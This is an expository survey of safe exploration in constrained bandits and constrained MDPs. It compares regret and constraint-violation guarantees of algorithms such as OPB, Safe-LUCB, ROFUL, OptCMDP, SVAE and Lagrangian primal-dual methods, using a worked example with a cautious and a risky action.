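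Other work requires the comparator to be safe in every round. Under this requirement, Anderson and colleagues obtain regret of order K^(5/8) and signed violation of order K^(3/4) for online convex optimisation without predictions. Both are sublinear, but the comparator may be much worse. In the game, a fixed policy that is safe in costly rounds can spend at most half the time. When half the rounds are costly, it earns an average of 0.25 per round, compared with 1 for always spending. The learner with 750 points after 1,000 rounds would have a regret of −500 against this comparator. Readers who see "sublinear regret under adversarial constraints" should therefore first check which comparator is used.

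Mannor and colleagues propose a target in between: the convex hull of the best reward in hindsight, taken as a function of the share of costly rounds. The convex hull is the largest convex function that never exceeds the original. In the game, this lowers the target from 1 to 0.5 when half the rounds are costly. They prove that a learner can always attain the convex hull and that, with a single constraint, no higher continuous target is attainable.

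#### One algorithm for stochastic and adversarial constraints

A designer may not know whether the costs will stay fixed. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm, WC-OPS, that covers both cases without requiring the designer to know which one holds. With stochastic constraints, its regret and positive violation are both of order √K, and it does not need Slater's condition. The best earlier method for both cases had regret and signed violation of order √K/ρ² or K^(3/4), whichever is smaller, and no bound on positive violation. At K = 10,000 and ρ = 0.2, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is the smaller of 2,500 and 1,000, while √K is 100.

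WC-OPS avoids Slater's condition because it has no multiplier to bound. Like SV-OPS, it keeps a set of policies that look feasible under optimistic costs and chooses among them. Its method of estimating the costs is new. While total violation stays within what random noise could explain, it uses the plain average of past observations. If violation rises further, it gives recent observations more weight, so the set of allowed policies follows the changing costs.

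For purely stochastic problems, Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithm had already achieved √K regret and positive violation without Slater's condition in 2020, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's advance is to keep that rate while also handling adversarial constraints.

The adversarial guarantee is much weaker. Signed violation is still of order √K, but regret is measured against only a fraction α = ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward. Here ρ is the margin by which some safe policy stays below the limit at every state and action it visits, in every episode. The fraction comes from mixing this safe policy with any other policy. If no cost exceeds the limit by more than 1, playing the other policy with probability α and the safe policy otherwise is feasible in every episode and earns at least α times the other policy's reward.

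At ρ = 0.2 the fraction is one sixth. In the running example, that guarantees a reward of 0.8/6, or about 0.13, per episode, less than the 0.3 that the cautious action earns. If ρ = 0, the violation bound still holds, but no reward is guaranteed. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) likewise uses a separate margin for adversarial constraints, based on a strategy that is strictly safe in every round.

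#### Bounds that grow with the amount of change

Most real environments are neither perfectly fixed nor controlled by an opponent. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure how far an environment departs from a fixed one. For costs, with a single constraint, the measure is

C_cost = min over fixed cost tables c of Σ_k Σ_(s,a) |c_k(s,a) − c(s,a)|,

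where c_k(s,a) is the mean cost in episode k. They define the same quantity for rewards, and C is the larger of the two. Regret and positive violation are then of order √K + C, apart from logarithms, even against a comparator that meets the constraint only on average. If the learner knows C, it widens each confidence interval by roughly C/n after n visits. If it doesn't, a master algorithm runs several copies with different guesses and learns which one to follow.

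If the risky action's mean cost rises from 0.7 to 0.9 for 100 of 10,000 episodes, C is 20, which is small compared with √K = 100. If the rise lasts for half of the run, C is 1,000 and dominates the bound. C measures total distance from one fixed environment, so a single permanent shift halfway through adds as much to C as thousands of short ones with the same total length. In Mannor and colleagues' game, C can grow in proportion to K, so the bound becomes uninformative and does not contradict their theorem.

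The table below gives the strongest violation guarantee that these results allow together with sublinear regret. Unless otherwise noted, regret is relative to the best policy that meets the limit on average.

| What is known or assumed beforehand | Violation guarantee |
|---|---|
| **Stochastic costs** | |
| Nothing, not even that a feasible policy exists | None |
| A feasible policy exists | Positive violation of order √K |
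| A strictly feasible policy exists, with ρ known or unknown | Positive violation constant in K, up to logarithms |
| One safe policy, with its cost exactly at the limit | Zero violation generally forces linear regret |
| One safe policy, with its cost known exactly or bounded below the limit | Zero violation |
| **Changing costs** | |
| Total change C, known or unknown | Positive violation of order √K + C |
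| Arbitrary change | None |
| Arbitrary change, comparator safe in every round | Sublinear violation, in online convex optimisation |

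## The one-step case: bandits with unknown costs

Safe exploration is easiest to analyse in a bandit, where the learner has no transition probabilities to estimate. The running example is a bandit. The main question is how a learner allowed zero violation can gather data on an action that it can't yet show to be safe.

The answer depends on what the limit applies to. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the policy, so the expected cost of the learner's randomised choice must be at most b in every episode. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) applies it to each action the learner plays. The second kind of limit lowers the best reward in the running example from 0.55 to 0.3, as the step limit did earlier.

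Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) point out in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that a limit on the cost of each action makes safe learning impossible if the costs of different actions are unrelated, because the learner can only measure an untested action's cost by playing it. A limit on expected cost avoids this problem because the learner can play an untested action with a small probability.

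### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about reward

The algorithm for unrelated actions, OPB (Optimism-Pessimism Bandit), starts with a baseline action whose cost and reward it knows. In each episode it does the following:

1. For every other action, it computes the average observed reward and cost, and a confidence radius w that shrinks as 1/√n after n plays.
2. It adds w to each cost estimate. The allowed set consists of all mixtures of actions whose expected cost is at most b at these pessimistic values.
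3. It adds a bonus αw to each reward estimate, where α is a fixed factor larger than 1, and picks the allowed mixture with the highest optimistic reward.
4. It draws an action from this mixture, plays it and records the result.

As long as the confidence intervals hold, every allowed mixture truly meets the limit, so the algorithm has zero violation. The allowed set is never empty because it always contains the baseline. Step 3 is a linear program, and some solution uses at most two actions, so the learner can check each action and each pair of actions instead of running a general solver.

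If the baseline's cost is unknown, the learner first plays only the baseline until it has a usable estimate of the margin d. In the 2020 analysis, this phase lasts between 8 ln(K²)/d² and 32 ln(K²)/d² episodes. At d = 0.2 and K = 10,000, that is 3,700 to 14,700 episodes, so the phase could be longer than the whole run.

### Why the bonus must grow as the margin shrinks

An ordinary optimistic learner uses α = 1. This isn't enough here, because pessimism about costs can exclude the best policy from the allowed set.

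Suppose the learner has played the risky action 100 times, so that w = 0.136, and both of its estimates are wrong by w, the largest error the intervals allow. It estimates the cost as 0.836 instead of 0.7 and the reward as 0.664 instead of 0.8. The pessimistic cost of the risky action is then 0.836 + 0.136 = 0.972. The best policy π* plays this action half the time and has a pessimistic cost of 0.636, so the learner is not allowed to use it.

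The learner can still follow π* with probability γ and the baseline otherwise. The apparent cost of this mixture is 0.3 + 0.336γ, which reaches the limit at γ = 0.595. At this γ, the mixture plays the risky action with probability 0.298, and its true reward is 0.449, 0.101 less than that of π*. With α = 1, its optimistic reward is also 0.449, because the bonus only offsets a reward estimate that is low by chance.

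This becomes a problem if there is a third action with reward 0.5 and cost 0.5, both already known to the learner. The best policy is still the even mixture of cautious and risky, which earns 0.55. But the learner compares 0.449 with 0.5 and plays the third action. It gathers no more data on the risky action, so its estimates never improve. It loses 0.05 in every remaining episode, so its regret is linear.

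A larger bonus prevents this. Let W be the average radius under π*, which is 0.068 here, and let G be the extra reward that π* earns compared with the baseline. The derivation has four steps:

- An estimate is wrong by at most one radius and the learner adds another, so π* appears to cost at most b + 2W.
- The baseline costs b − d. A mixture of the two is therefore allowed if the share of π* is γ = d/(d + 2W).
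- Dilution loses a reward of (1 − γ)G.
- The mixture's optimistic reward is higher than its true reward by at least γ(α − 1)W, since one radius may go towards correcting a low estimate.

The bonus covers the loss if γ(α − 1)W ≥ (1 − γ)G. Since (1 − γ)/γ = 2W/d, this simplifies to

α ≥ 1 + 2G/d.

W cancels, so the same α works in every episode. In the example, G = 0.25 and d = 0.2, which gives α = 3.5. The risky action's optimistic reward becomes 0.664 + 3.5 × 0.136 = 1.14, and the diluted policy's becomes 0.3 + 0.298 × 0.84 = 0.55. The learner now prefers the diluted policy to the third action and keeps collecting data. No action can earn 1.14, so this value is no longer a plausible estimate of the reward. It also compensates for the caution about cost, and capping it at 1 would bring the problem back.

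The learner doesn't know G. The 2024 version replaces it with its largest possible value, 1 − r₀, where r₀ is the baseline's reward, so a baseline that already earns nearly the maximum needs hardly any extra bonus, even if its margin is small. This gives α = 8 in the example. The 2020 version doesn't use r₀ and gets 1 + 2/d = 11. One lemma in its main text states a condition that would allow 1 + 1/d, but the proof requires 1 + 2/d, the value in the theorem.

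The factor carries over to the regret. With the larger bonus, the chosen policy's optimistic reward is never below the true reward of π*, so the regret of an episode is at most α + 1 times the average radius of the policy played. Adding up the radii as in the first section gives

regret of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) · √(AK),

apart from logarithms. The constants are large. With δ = 0.05, the 2024 theorem bounds regret in the two-action example by about 35,000 at K = 10,000, whereas always playing the baseline loses only 2,500. The bound falls below the baseline's regret after about 2.8 million episodes. This is a worst-case figure, and the algorithm may do much better. In the 2020 simulations with four actions, it kept to the limit and approached the best reward, though its regret rose as the researchers lowered the limit towards the baseline's cost. The lower bound in both versions has no term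 of the form √K/d, so it leaves open whether the factor is necessary; a later section returns to this.

### A limit on every action

When the limit applies to each action, the usual way to relate the actions' costs is to assume linearity. Each action is a list of D numbers, called features, and its expected cost is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights.

The running example becomes linear if the learner chooses a dose x between 0 and 1, with reward 0.3 + 0.5x and cost 0.3 + 0.4x. A dose of 0 is the cautious action and a dose of 1 is the risky one. The best dose is 0.5, which costs exactly 0.5 and earns 0.55. At first, the learner can safely give a dose of 2/7, which equals the initial probability of the risky action under a limit on expected cost. A smaller dose reduces the drug's effect but not the noise, so at this dose the learner needs 3.5 times as many episodes to estimate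 the slope as it would if it played the full risky action with probability 2/7.

Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, handles this in two phases. It first plays random actions from a small region that is safe for every weight vector of the permitted size. Then it computes which actions are safe under all the weights consistent with its data, and plays the most promising of them. The algorithm does not observe costs separately, but it can infer them from the losses because the same unknown weights determine both.

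Their bound is of order K^(2/3), which is 464 at K = 10,000, compared with 100 for √K. Suppose the first phase lasts n episodes, and the learner may lose a constant amount in each. After this phase, its estimate of the safe region's edge still falls short of the true edge by about 1/√n. If the best action lies on the edge, the learner loses about that much in each remaining episode. The total loss, about n + K/√n, is smallest when n is of order K^(2/3), and the total is then also of order K^(2/3).

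The loss disappears if the best action lies below the limit by a known positive gap. An exploration phase of order ln K divided by the square of the gap is then long enough to show that the best action is safe, and regret returns to √K. A learner that doesn't know the gap can estimate a lower bound on it while exploring. Amani and colleagues tested this variant in simulations but did not prove a separate regret bound for it.

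Assuming a positive gap is restrictive, because the gap can be positive only when the limit does not change which action is best. In the setting of Amani and colleagues, rewards are linear and the actions form a convex set, so every point on the line between two actions is also an action. If the gap were positive and a better action lay beyond the limit, a small step towards it from the best safe action would still be safe and would earn more, which is a contradiction. When the limit does change which action is best, the gap is therefore zero and only the K^(2/3) bound applies.

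That rate is only an upper bound, and Amani and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could beat it. Pacchiano and colleagues' LC-LUCB does so when the learner observes costs separately. It applies the enlarged bonus to individual actions and achieves regret of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) · D√K, even when the best action is exactly at the limit. It requires the action set to be star-convex around the baseline, meaning that the set contains the whole line from the baseline to every other action. The learner can then dilute an action by moving along this line instead of tossing a coin. Under Amani and colleagues' original feedback, the method achieves regret of order √K only in special cases.

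### Choosing a direction, and the shape of the safe set

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) offers an alternative to the enlarged bonus for making the learner try a policy that it can't yet play in full. Its algorithm, ROFUL, chooses an action's direction and distance separately. It finds the best action under optimistic rewards and optimistic costs, then scales that action down towards zero, the baseline, until its pessimistic cost is within the limit. S-OPS does much the same with policies.

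This approach works for the unlucky learner with three actions without a larger bonus. The optimistic cost of the risky action is 0.836 − 0.136 = 0.7, so the even mixture still looks feasible, and its optimistic reward of 0.55 beats 0.5. The learner picks this mixture and scales it down until the risky action has probability 0.298. The factor 1/d appears only in the regret analysis, where it measures how far the learner had to scale down. Hutchinson and colleagues found that ROFUL does better than the method with the enlarged bonus when the constraint is less restrictive.

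The table shows how these regret bounds depend on D and K, omitting the margins and logarithms. Safe-LTS, an earlier algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues, draws its reward weights at random from an enlarged range.

| Algorithm | Method | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Fixed exploration phase | K^(2/3), or √K with a known positive gap |
| Safe-LTS | Random draw of reward weights | D^(3/2)√K |
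| LC-LUCB | Enlarged bonus | D√K |
| ROFUL | Optimistic direction, scaled down | D√K |
| ROFUL, best direction clearly ahead | As above, then only one direction | D²/Δ + √K |
| Safe-PE | Elimination of directions in phases | √(DK) |

Δ is the gap in reward between the best action and the best safe action in any other direction, and the learner must know it. After playing one direction enough times, the learner can be confident that it is the best one. Only the distance along that direction remains unknown, so D drops out of the √K term. Safe-PE, also by Hutchinson and colleagues, requires the action set to consist of finitely many lines from the baseline. At D = 100, Safe-PE improves the rate by a factor of 10.

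For more general problems, whether regret is sublinear can depend on the shape of the constraint set. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, define the "sharpness" of a set to measure this difficulty. For example, if the best action is at the tip of a corner, a learner that is uncertain by an amount w must stay w away from both edges. The closest it can get to the best action is then about 1.4w in a right-angled corner, but about 11.5w, or eight times as far, in a corner of 10 degrees.

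Some problems include an action that is always safe. In *Safety by Design* (2026), the learner chooses the size of an action after seeing a description of the current case, and the limit applies to the realised cost. A size of zero is always safe, so the learner doesn't need to be given a baseline. The best choice is either zero or the largest feasible size, depending on whether acting helps in that case. For smooth nonlinear costs, Gaussian-process methods also start from an action known to be safe.

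### Accepting a few unsafe plays

A learner without a baseline can be optimistic about both reward and cost, and accept that it will sometimes play an unsafe action. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, analyse this approach with a cost limit on each action. Their learner plays every action once. From then on, it plays the action with the highest plausible reward among those whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit.

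The benchmark is the best single safe action. Each episode incurs a penalty equal to the reward shortfall or the excess cost, whichever is larger, so extra reward from an unsafe action can't offset its cost. The expected number of unsafe plays grows only as ln K. In the running example, the leading term of the bound is about 112 plays of the risky action in 10,000 episodes, with a total penalty of about 22. After that, the learner almost always plays the cautious action and earns 0.3.

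Chen and colleagues defend this lower reward by pointing to clinical trials, where a limit on expected cost allows harm to continue, as in the earlier injury example. With a limit of 0.1, the best policy may give a tenth of all patients a treatment that is certain to harm them, for as long as the trial runs. Under their penalty, the number of patients to whom a good learner gives this treatment grows only logarithmically. If even a few early harms are unacceptable, the learner again needs a baseline.

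With linear costs, a logarithmic bound is no longer possible in general. Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama prove in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (2022) that regret and violations must be of order √K even on some problems where the best corner of the safe set is far better than the others. In the dose example, the learner soon learns that the highest safe dose is best, but it has to keep refining its estimate of that dose. If errors below a fixed precision don't matter, their doubly optimistic algorithm achieves bounds of order ln²K for both regret and violations.

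Other methods allow early violations and offset them later. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) proves that cumulative violation returns to zero after a number of episodes of order D² ln²K/ρ⁴. This violation must be signed, since cumulative positive violation never decreases. At D = 2, ρ = 0.2 and K = 10,000, the expression gives about 212,000 episodes, ignoring constants, so the guarantee would take effect long after the run had ended.

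### Rewards that change

Pessimism about costs keeps the learner safe whatever the rewards are, because the allowed set depends only on cost data. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, 2025) uses this to achieve zero violation under adversarial losses. Its regret bound has one term for the difficulty of satisfying the constraints and another for ordinary learning. Both depend on the losses that actually occur, so the bound can be much smaller than √K on an easy sequence.

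Zuo and Stradi give a worst-case bound of order √K/ρ. They note that the main analysis assumes the learner knows the strategy with the largest margin and its expected costs, so d = ρ, as in the running example.

If the costs change too, the bounds again grow with the amount of change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, 2026) allows losses to change arbitrarily and uses C to measure only the change in constraints. When the learner observes costs only for the actions it plays, positive violation is of order √K + C and regret is of order √K + C√K. The earlier bound for CMDPs was √K + C for both, but its C also counted changes in rewards. At K = 10,000 and C = 20, the new expressions are 120 for violation and 2,100 for regret. At C = 100, the regret expression exceeds the number of episodes, while the violation expression is 200.

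## Planning optimistically by linear programming

When an episode has several steps, the learner must find out where its actions lead as well as what costs they incur. If the user has no safe baseline but can accept positive violation of order √K, the learner can be optimistic about both and find the best plan by linear programming.

### The program when everything is known

If the learner knew r, c and P, it could find π* by choosing the occupancy measure q that maximises Σ q_h(s,a) · r_h(s,a) under four conditions:

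- Cost: Σ q_h(s,a) · c_h(s,a) ≤ b.
- Start: at step 1, the entries for the starting state add up to 1 and all others are 0.
- Flow: for every state s′ and every step h from 2 to H, Σ_a q_h(s′,a) = Σ_(s,a) P_(h−1)(s′|s,a) · q_(h−1)(s,a).
- Sign: no entry is negative.

The flow condition requires the learner to act in a state exactly as often as it arrives there. Any table q that meets the start, flow and sign conditions corresponds to some policy. The objective and constraints are linear in q, so a standard solver can find the optimum. In the running example, the program maximises 0.3q₁ + 0.8q₂ subject to 0.3q₁ + 0.7q₂ ≤ 0.5 and q₁ + q₂ = 1, and the solution is q₁ = q₂ = 1/2.

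The solution rarely randomises much. At a corner of the feasible region, it has at most one non-zero entry for each state-step pair the policy reaches, plus one for each cost limit. With a single limit, some optimal policy therefore randomises between two actions in at most one state at one step, and acts deterministically everywhere else.

### OptCMDP, step by step

OptCMDP, the first of the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analyse, solves an optimistic version of this program before every episode:

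1. From all earlier episodes, it computes the average reward, the average cost and the observed frequency of each next state, for every state, action and step.
2. It builds confidence intervals around these estimates. The radius for rewards and costs is of order 1/√n after n visits. For a transition with estimated probability P̂, it is of order √(P̂(1 − P̂)/n) + 1/n, which is much smaller when the transition is nearly certain or nearly impossible.
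3. It raises every reward to the top of its interval and lowers every cost to the bottom.
4. It chooses a policy and a set of transition probabilities together, so that the planned reward is as high as possible and the planned cost is at most b.
5. It plays the policy for one episode and adds the results to its data.

Step 4 is no longer a linear program in q, because the flow condition now multiplies two unknowns, P and q. The remedy is to make the product itself the variable:

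z_h(s,a,s′) = q_h(s,a) · P_h(s′|s,a),

the probability that the learner is in s at step h, takes action a and then moves to s′. Summing z over s′ gives back q, so reward, cost and flow are all linear in z. The confidence intervals for the transitions are linear as well. If w is the radius for a transition, the condition is

(P̂ − w) · Σ_y z_h(s,a,y) ≤ z_h(s,a,s′) ≤ (P̂ + w) · Σ_y z_h(s,a,y).

Suppose the learner estimates that an action leads to s′ with probability 0.6, give or take 0.1, and the plan takes this action with probability 0.5. The entry for s′ can then range from 0.25 to 0.35. The solver picks the value that helps the plan most, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the corresponding transition probability. This extended linear program has about S²AH variables, compared with SAH for the ordinary one.

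### Why positive violation comes at no extra price

The proof requires two properties, which both hold as long as the confidence intervals contain the true values. First, π* is feasible in every episode, because lowering the costs cannot rule it out, as in the first section, and the program's constraints also allow the true transition probabilities. Second, the values are optimistic, meaning that the planned reward of the selected policy is at least V_r(π*), because π* paired with the true transitions is always a feasible solution.

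Because of the first property, the user can also treat a program with no solution as a warning. Either an interval has failed, which happens with probability at most δ, or no policy can meet the limit.

If the true cost of the policy π_k exceeds the limit b in episode k, the excess is at most the difference between its true and planned costs, because its planned cost was at most b. That difference comes only from estimation errors, and is at most the sum of the confidence widths along the episode, weighted by how likely the policy is to visit each state and action. An episode below the limit adds nothing to the violation. Because the bound applies to each episode separately, the sum of the positive parts has the same bound as the sum of the signed amounts. The same argument bounds strong regret, because an episode's shortfall in reward is at most the difference between its planned and true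 rewards.

The optimistic planner from the first section, which played the risky action with probability 0.76 after 100 plays, shows this in numbers. Its planned cost was 0.5 and its true cost 0.603. The excess of 0.103 is 0.76 times the radius of 0.136. (The cost estimate in that example was exactly right. If it had been too low by chance, the excess could have been up to two radii times the probability.)

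The guarantee covers every episode count up to K at once, so the user can stop early and still rely on it.

### How large the bound is

Counting visits gives the size of the bound. Let N be the largest number of states that any action can lead to in one step.

- The learner makes HK decisions, spread over SAH combinations of state, action and step. By the summing argument from the first section, the terms 1/√n add up to at most about 2H√(SAK).
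- The transition radii for one action add up to about √(N/n) over its possible next states.
- A wrong belief about the next state can change the rest of the episode's total by up to H.

Multiplying these together gives, for both strong regret and positive violation,

Õ(H²√(SNAK)),

plus a term that doesn't grow with K. The theorem as printed has Õ(√(SNH⁴K)), which is the same expression without A. That must be a slip, because the paper's own lemmas produce the factor A. In a bandit, where S, N and H are all 1, the printed version would also give regret of order √K for any number of actions, which contradicts the lower bound of order √(AK).

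Another version of the result appears in comparison tables. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) restates it as H²√(S³AK), because it takes N to be the number of possible transitions in the whole environment, up to S²A. Under Efroni and colleagues' definition, N is at most S.

For an environment with S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and N = 2, run for a million episodes, the printed expression gives about 450,000, the corrected one a million, and Liu and colleagues' version 7 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither regret nor violation can exceed HK, which is 10 million here, so the last bound is barely better than no guarantee.

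### A smaller program with a worse constant

The extended program takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 states and the same A and H as above, it has 50 million variables, and the learner must solve it again before every episode. OptCMDP-bonus reduces this to the ordinary program with 50,000 variables. It fixes the transition probabilities at their estimates and accounts for all the uncertainty in the rewards and costs. For each state and action, it computes a bonus equal to the cost radius plus H times the sum of the transition radii, then adds the bonus to the reward and subtracts it from the cost.

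The term that grows with K is the same as before, but the constant term is much larger. Early in learning the bonuses are large, so planned rewards can be far above H and planned costs far below zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a planner truncates such values to the possible range at each step of backward induction. There is no obvious way to do this in a linear program over occupancy measures. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether any efficient algorithm can do it.

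| S = 10, A = 5, H = 10, N = 2 | OptCMDP | OptCMDP-bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the program | 5,000 | 500 |
| Growing term after a million episodes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Constant term | 0.5 million | 150 million |
| Episodes until the bound falls below HK | about 79,000 | about 15 million |

These figures again leave out numerical constants and logarithms. For OptCMDP, the constant term restores a factor S that the printed theorem also omits. The table compares guarantees, and the bonus variant may perform far better than its bound. But a user who wants a guarantee for fewer than several million episodes should solve the larger program if the number of states is small enough. If even the smaller program is too large, multiplier methods avoid linear programming, but their guarantees are weaker.

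Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP raises the estimated costs instead of lowering them, which gives zero violation but requires a known safe policy.

### Faster rates from gaps between corners

The √K bounds hold even in the hardest environments. An instance-dependent bound depends on properties of the particular environment and can grow much more slowly when they are favourable. In a bandit without costs, the relevant property is the gap between the best action and the next best. Once the learner has enough data to detect this gap, it stops choosing worse actions.

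A cost limit removes this kind of gap, because the best policy may randomise. In the running example, playing the risky action with probability 0.499 instead of 0.5 earns only 0.0005 less, and probabilities closer to 0.5 reduce the difference further. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, instead compare the corners of the feasible region. There are finitely many corners, so there is a positive gap between the best and the next best. The example has two corners. Always playing the cautious action earns 0.3, and playing each action half the time earns 0.55.

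The method first identifies which actions the best corner uses. It deletes one action at a time from the estimated program and solves the program again. If the value drops by more than estimation error could explain, the action is necessary. Deleting the risky action lowers the value from 0.55 to 0.3, which is easy to detect. A similar test shows which cost limits bind. These tests reduce the problem to a set of linear equations, here 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.5.

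Solving these equations with estimated costs would leave an error of order 1/√n in round n, and these errors would add up to order √K. Jiang and Ye avoid this by updating the right-hand side to the remaining budget per round. Suppose the budget for 1,000 rounds is 500 and the learner has used 260 after 500 rounds. It now aims for 240/500 = 0.48 per round, and plays the risky action with probability 0.45. The learner corrects each error in the opposite direction, and the cumulative errors in reward and cost grow only logarithmically.

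Jiang and Ye's method needs on the order of 1/ε samples, instead of the usual 1/ε², to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and which exceeds the limit by at most ε. Earlier work on linear programs with data arriving over time generally assumed non-degeneracy, which rules out ties between optimal solutions. Jiang and Ye don't need this assumption, because their method picks one optimal corner and keeps to it. But they assume a strong form of Slater's condition, in which every state has an action that uses no resources.

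The faster rate does not replace OptCMDP's guarantee, because the corrections work by cancellation and so reduce signed violation. A learner that aims at a cost of exactly 0.5 but misses by about 1/√n each time exceeds the limit in many episodes, and its positive violation can still be of order √K. The same difficulty arose in the dose example, where the learner knew which corner was best but not exactly where it was.

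The other reason is that the main result assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any requested state and action. Violations while collecting these samples don't count. For learning in the real environment, Jiang and Ye collect data with a fixed policy that keeps visiting every state and action, regardless of the regret or violations this causes.

The factors other than ε can also cancel the gain. Without cost limits, the gap-dependent bound grows as S⁴, while the best worst-case bound grows as S. With ten states, this difference is a factor of 1,000, which outweighs the better dependence on ε until ε is below 0.001, even before counting the bound's other factors, which include the size of the gap.

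### Step limits and the safe subgraph

A limit on each step's mean cost makes fast rates for positive violation possible, because the learner only has to know whether an action's mean cost exceeds τ. Under a limit on expected total cost, how much the learner should randomise depends on the exact values.

A step limit also makes backward induction work again, because whether an action is allowed no longer depends on costs incurred elsewhere. An action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to has a safe action at the next step. Applying this rule backwards from the last step identifies every safe state and action. Zuo and colleagues call the result the safe subgraph.

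SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration) learns this subgraph optimistically, without a linear program. Before each episode, it applies the backward rule using the lowest plausible costs and only the next states it has observed. With high probability, this keeps every truly safe action, just as OptCMDP always keeps π*. SVAE then plays the remaining action with the highest optimistic value. If no actions remain in a state, it chooses from all the actions available there. SVAE assumes only that a safe policy exists from the starting state.

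With high probability, its step-wise violation is at most

Õ(H√(SAK) + S²AH²).

If every mean cost above τ exceeds it by at least Δ_c, the violation is also at most Õ(SAH/Δ_c + S²AH²), which grows only with powers of ln K. The first term comes from actions whose mean cost exceeds τ. Ruling out an action with an excess of Δ_c takes about 1/Δ_c² plays, each adding Δ_c to the violation, so the total for that action is about 1/Δ_c. In the running example with τ = 0.5, the learner needed 185 plays to put the risky action's interval above the limit, for a violation of 37. With an excess of 0.05, each play would add less to the violation, but the learner would need about 2,950 plays, for a violation of 148.

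The S²AH² term comes from dead ends, which are states where every action's cost is too high. A low-cost action may lead to a dead end, and the learner can't know this until it has been there. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), which studies costs that depend only on the state, has the same term. Its analysis shows that such surprises occur at most S²AH times, and each can cause violations in at most the H steps of one episode.

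In the ten-state environment with Δ_c = 0.2, the cost term is 2,500 and the dead-end term is 50,000, so the gap-dependent bound is 52,500, ignoring logarithms. The general bound is about 121,000 after a million episodes, little more than twice the gap-dependent one. After 100 million episodes, the general bound grows to about 757,000, while the gap-dependent one stays at 52,500, again ignoring logarithms.

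#### What makes an instance easy

SVAE's regret bound separates two kinds of difficulty:

Õ(√(SAH · min{V_Σ, K·Var*}) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH²).

Var* is the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy. V_Σ is the total variance the learner encountered, counting each episode only up to its first unsafe action. C measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions that a learner could encounter while following a safe policy.

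An action that exceeds τ by 0.2 adds 1/0.2² = 25 to C. An action that is unsafe only because it can lead to a dead end adds the dead end's difficulty divided by the probability of reaching it. For example, if an action stays within τ itself but has a 1% chance of reaching a state whose only option exceeds τ by 0.2, it adds 25/0.01 = 2,500. The learner needs many tries to discover this danger, even though the action may hardly affect the variance of the reward.

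An instance is easy if rewards vary little within the safe region, unsafe actions are clearly too costly, and no dead end can be reached only through rare events. If Var* = 0, regret grows only with powers of ln K once K exceeds C. In the ten-state environment, if every unsafe action's own cost exceeds τ by at least 0.2, C is at most SAH/0.2² = 12,500, so the second term stops growing after at most 12,500 episodes.

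Safety limits can make the reward easier to learn. For example, a robot might be able to cross a room by a predictable corridor or by a slippery floor that sends it in random directions. If the limit rules out the floor, the learner no longer needs to know what happens there. Zuo and colleagues prove that the variance due to random transitions is at most B·D_V²/4, where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path and D_V is the largest difference in future reward between the possible outcomes of one such transition. With two random transitions whose outcomes differ by at most 1, this variance is at most 0.5. They also give examples with identical rewards and transitions in which changing only the costs removes the variance.

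In the worst case, the regret bound returns to order S√(AH³K). Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on both the variance and C, so finding the safe actions can add substantial regret even in an environment with no variance. In the part that depends on C, their upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of H√S, which is about 32 in the ten-state environment. It is not known which bound is closer to the best achievable regret.

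## Primal-dual methods with Lagrange multipliers

The linear programs in OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus become impractical when there are many states. Many widely used algorithms instead replace the constraint with a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier λ, and adjust λ as they learn. Efroni and colleagues analysed two such methods, both with regret of order √K, but their theorems for these methods bound only signed violation.

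### Replacing the limit with a price

The Lagrangian of a policy is its expected reward minus λ times the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ · (V_c(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, the term λb in the Lagrangian is constant. The rest is the expected total of r_h(s,a) − λ · c_h(s,a) over the episode. The best policy is therefore the optimal policy for an ordinary decision process with this reward and no cost limit, and backward induction can find it.

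It remains to find the right price. Let D(λ) be the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. Since π* is feasible, its penalty is never positive, so D(λ) is at least V_r(π*) for every λ ≥ 0. Strong duality means that the smallest value of D(λ) is exactly V_r(π*). It holds for CMDPs because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. In the running example,

D(λ) = max{0.3 + 0.2λ, 0.8 − 0.2λ},

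where the first term is the value of the cautious action and the second that of the risky one. The two lines cross at λ* = 1.25, where D is 0.55, the reward of π*.

Strong duality also justifies the earlier bound λ* ≤ H/ρ, which relies on a policy π_s that stays ρ below the limit. With several constraints, the same bound applies to the sum of their multipliers.

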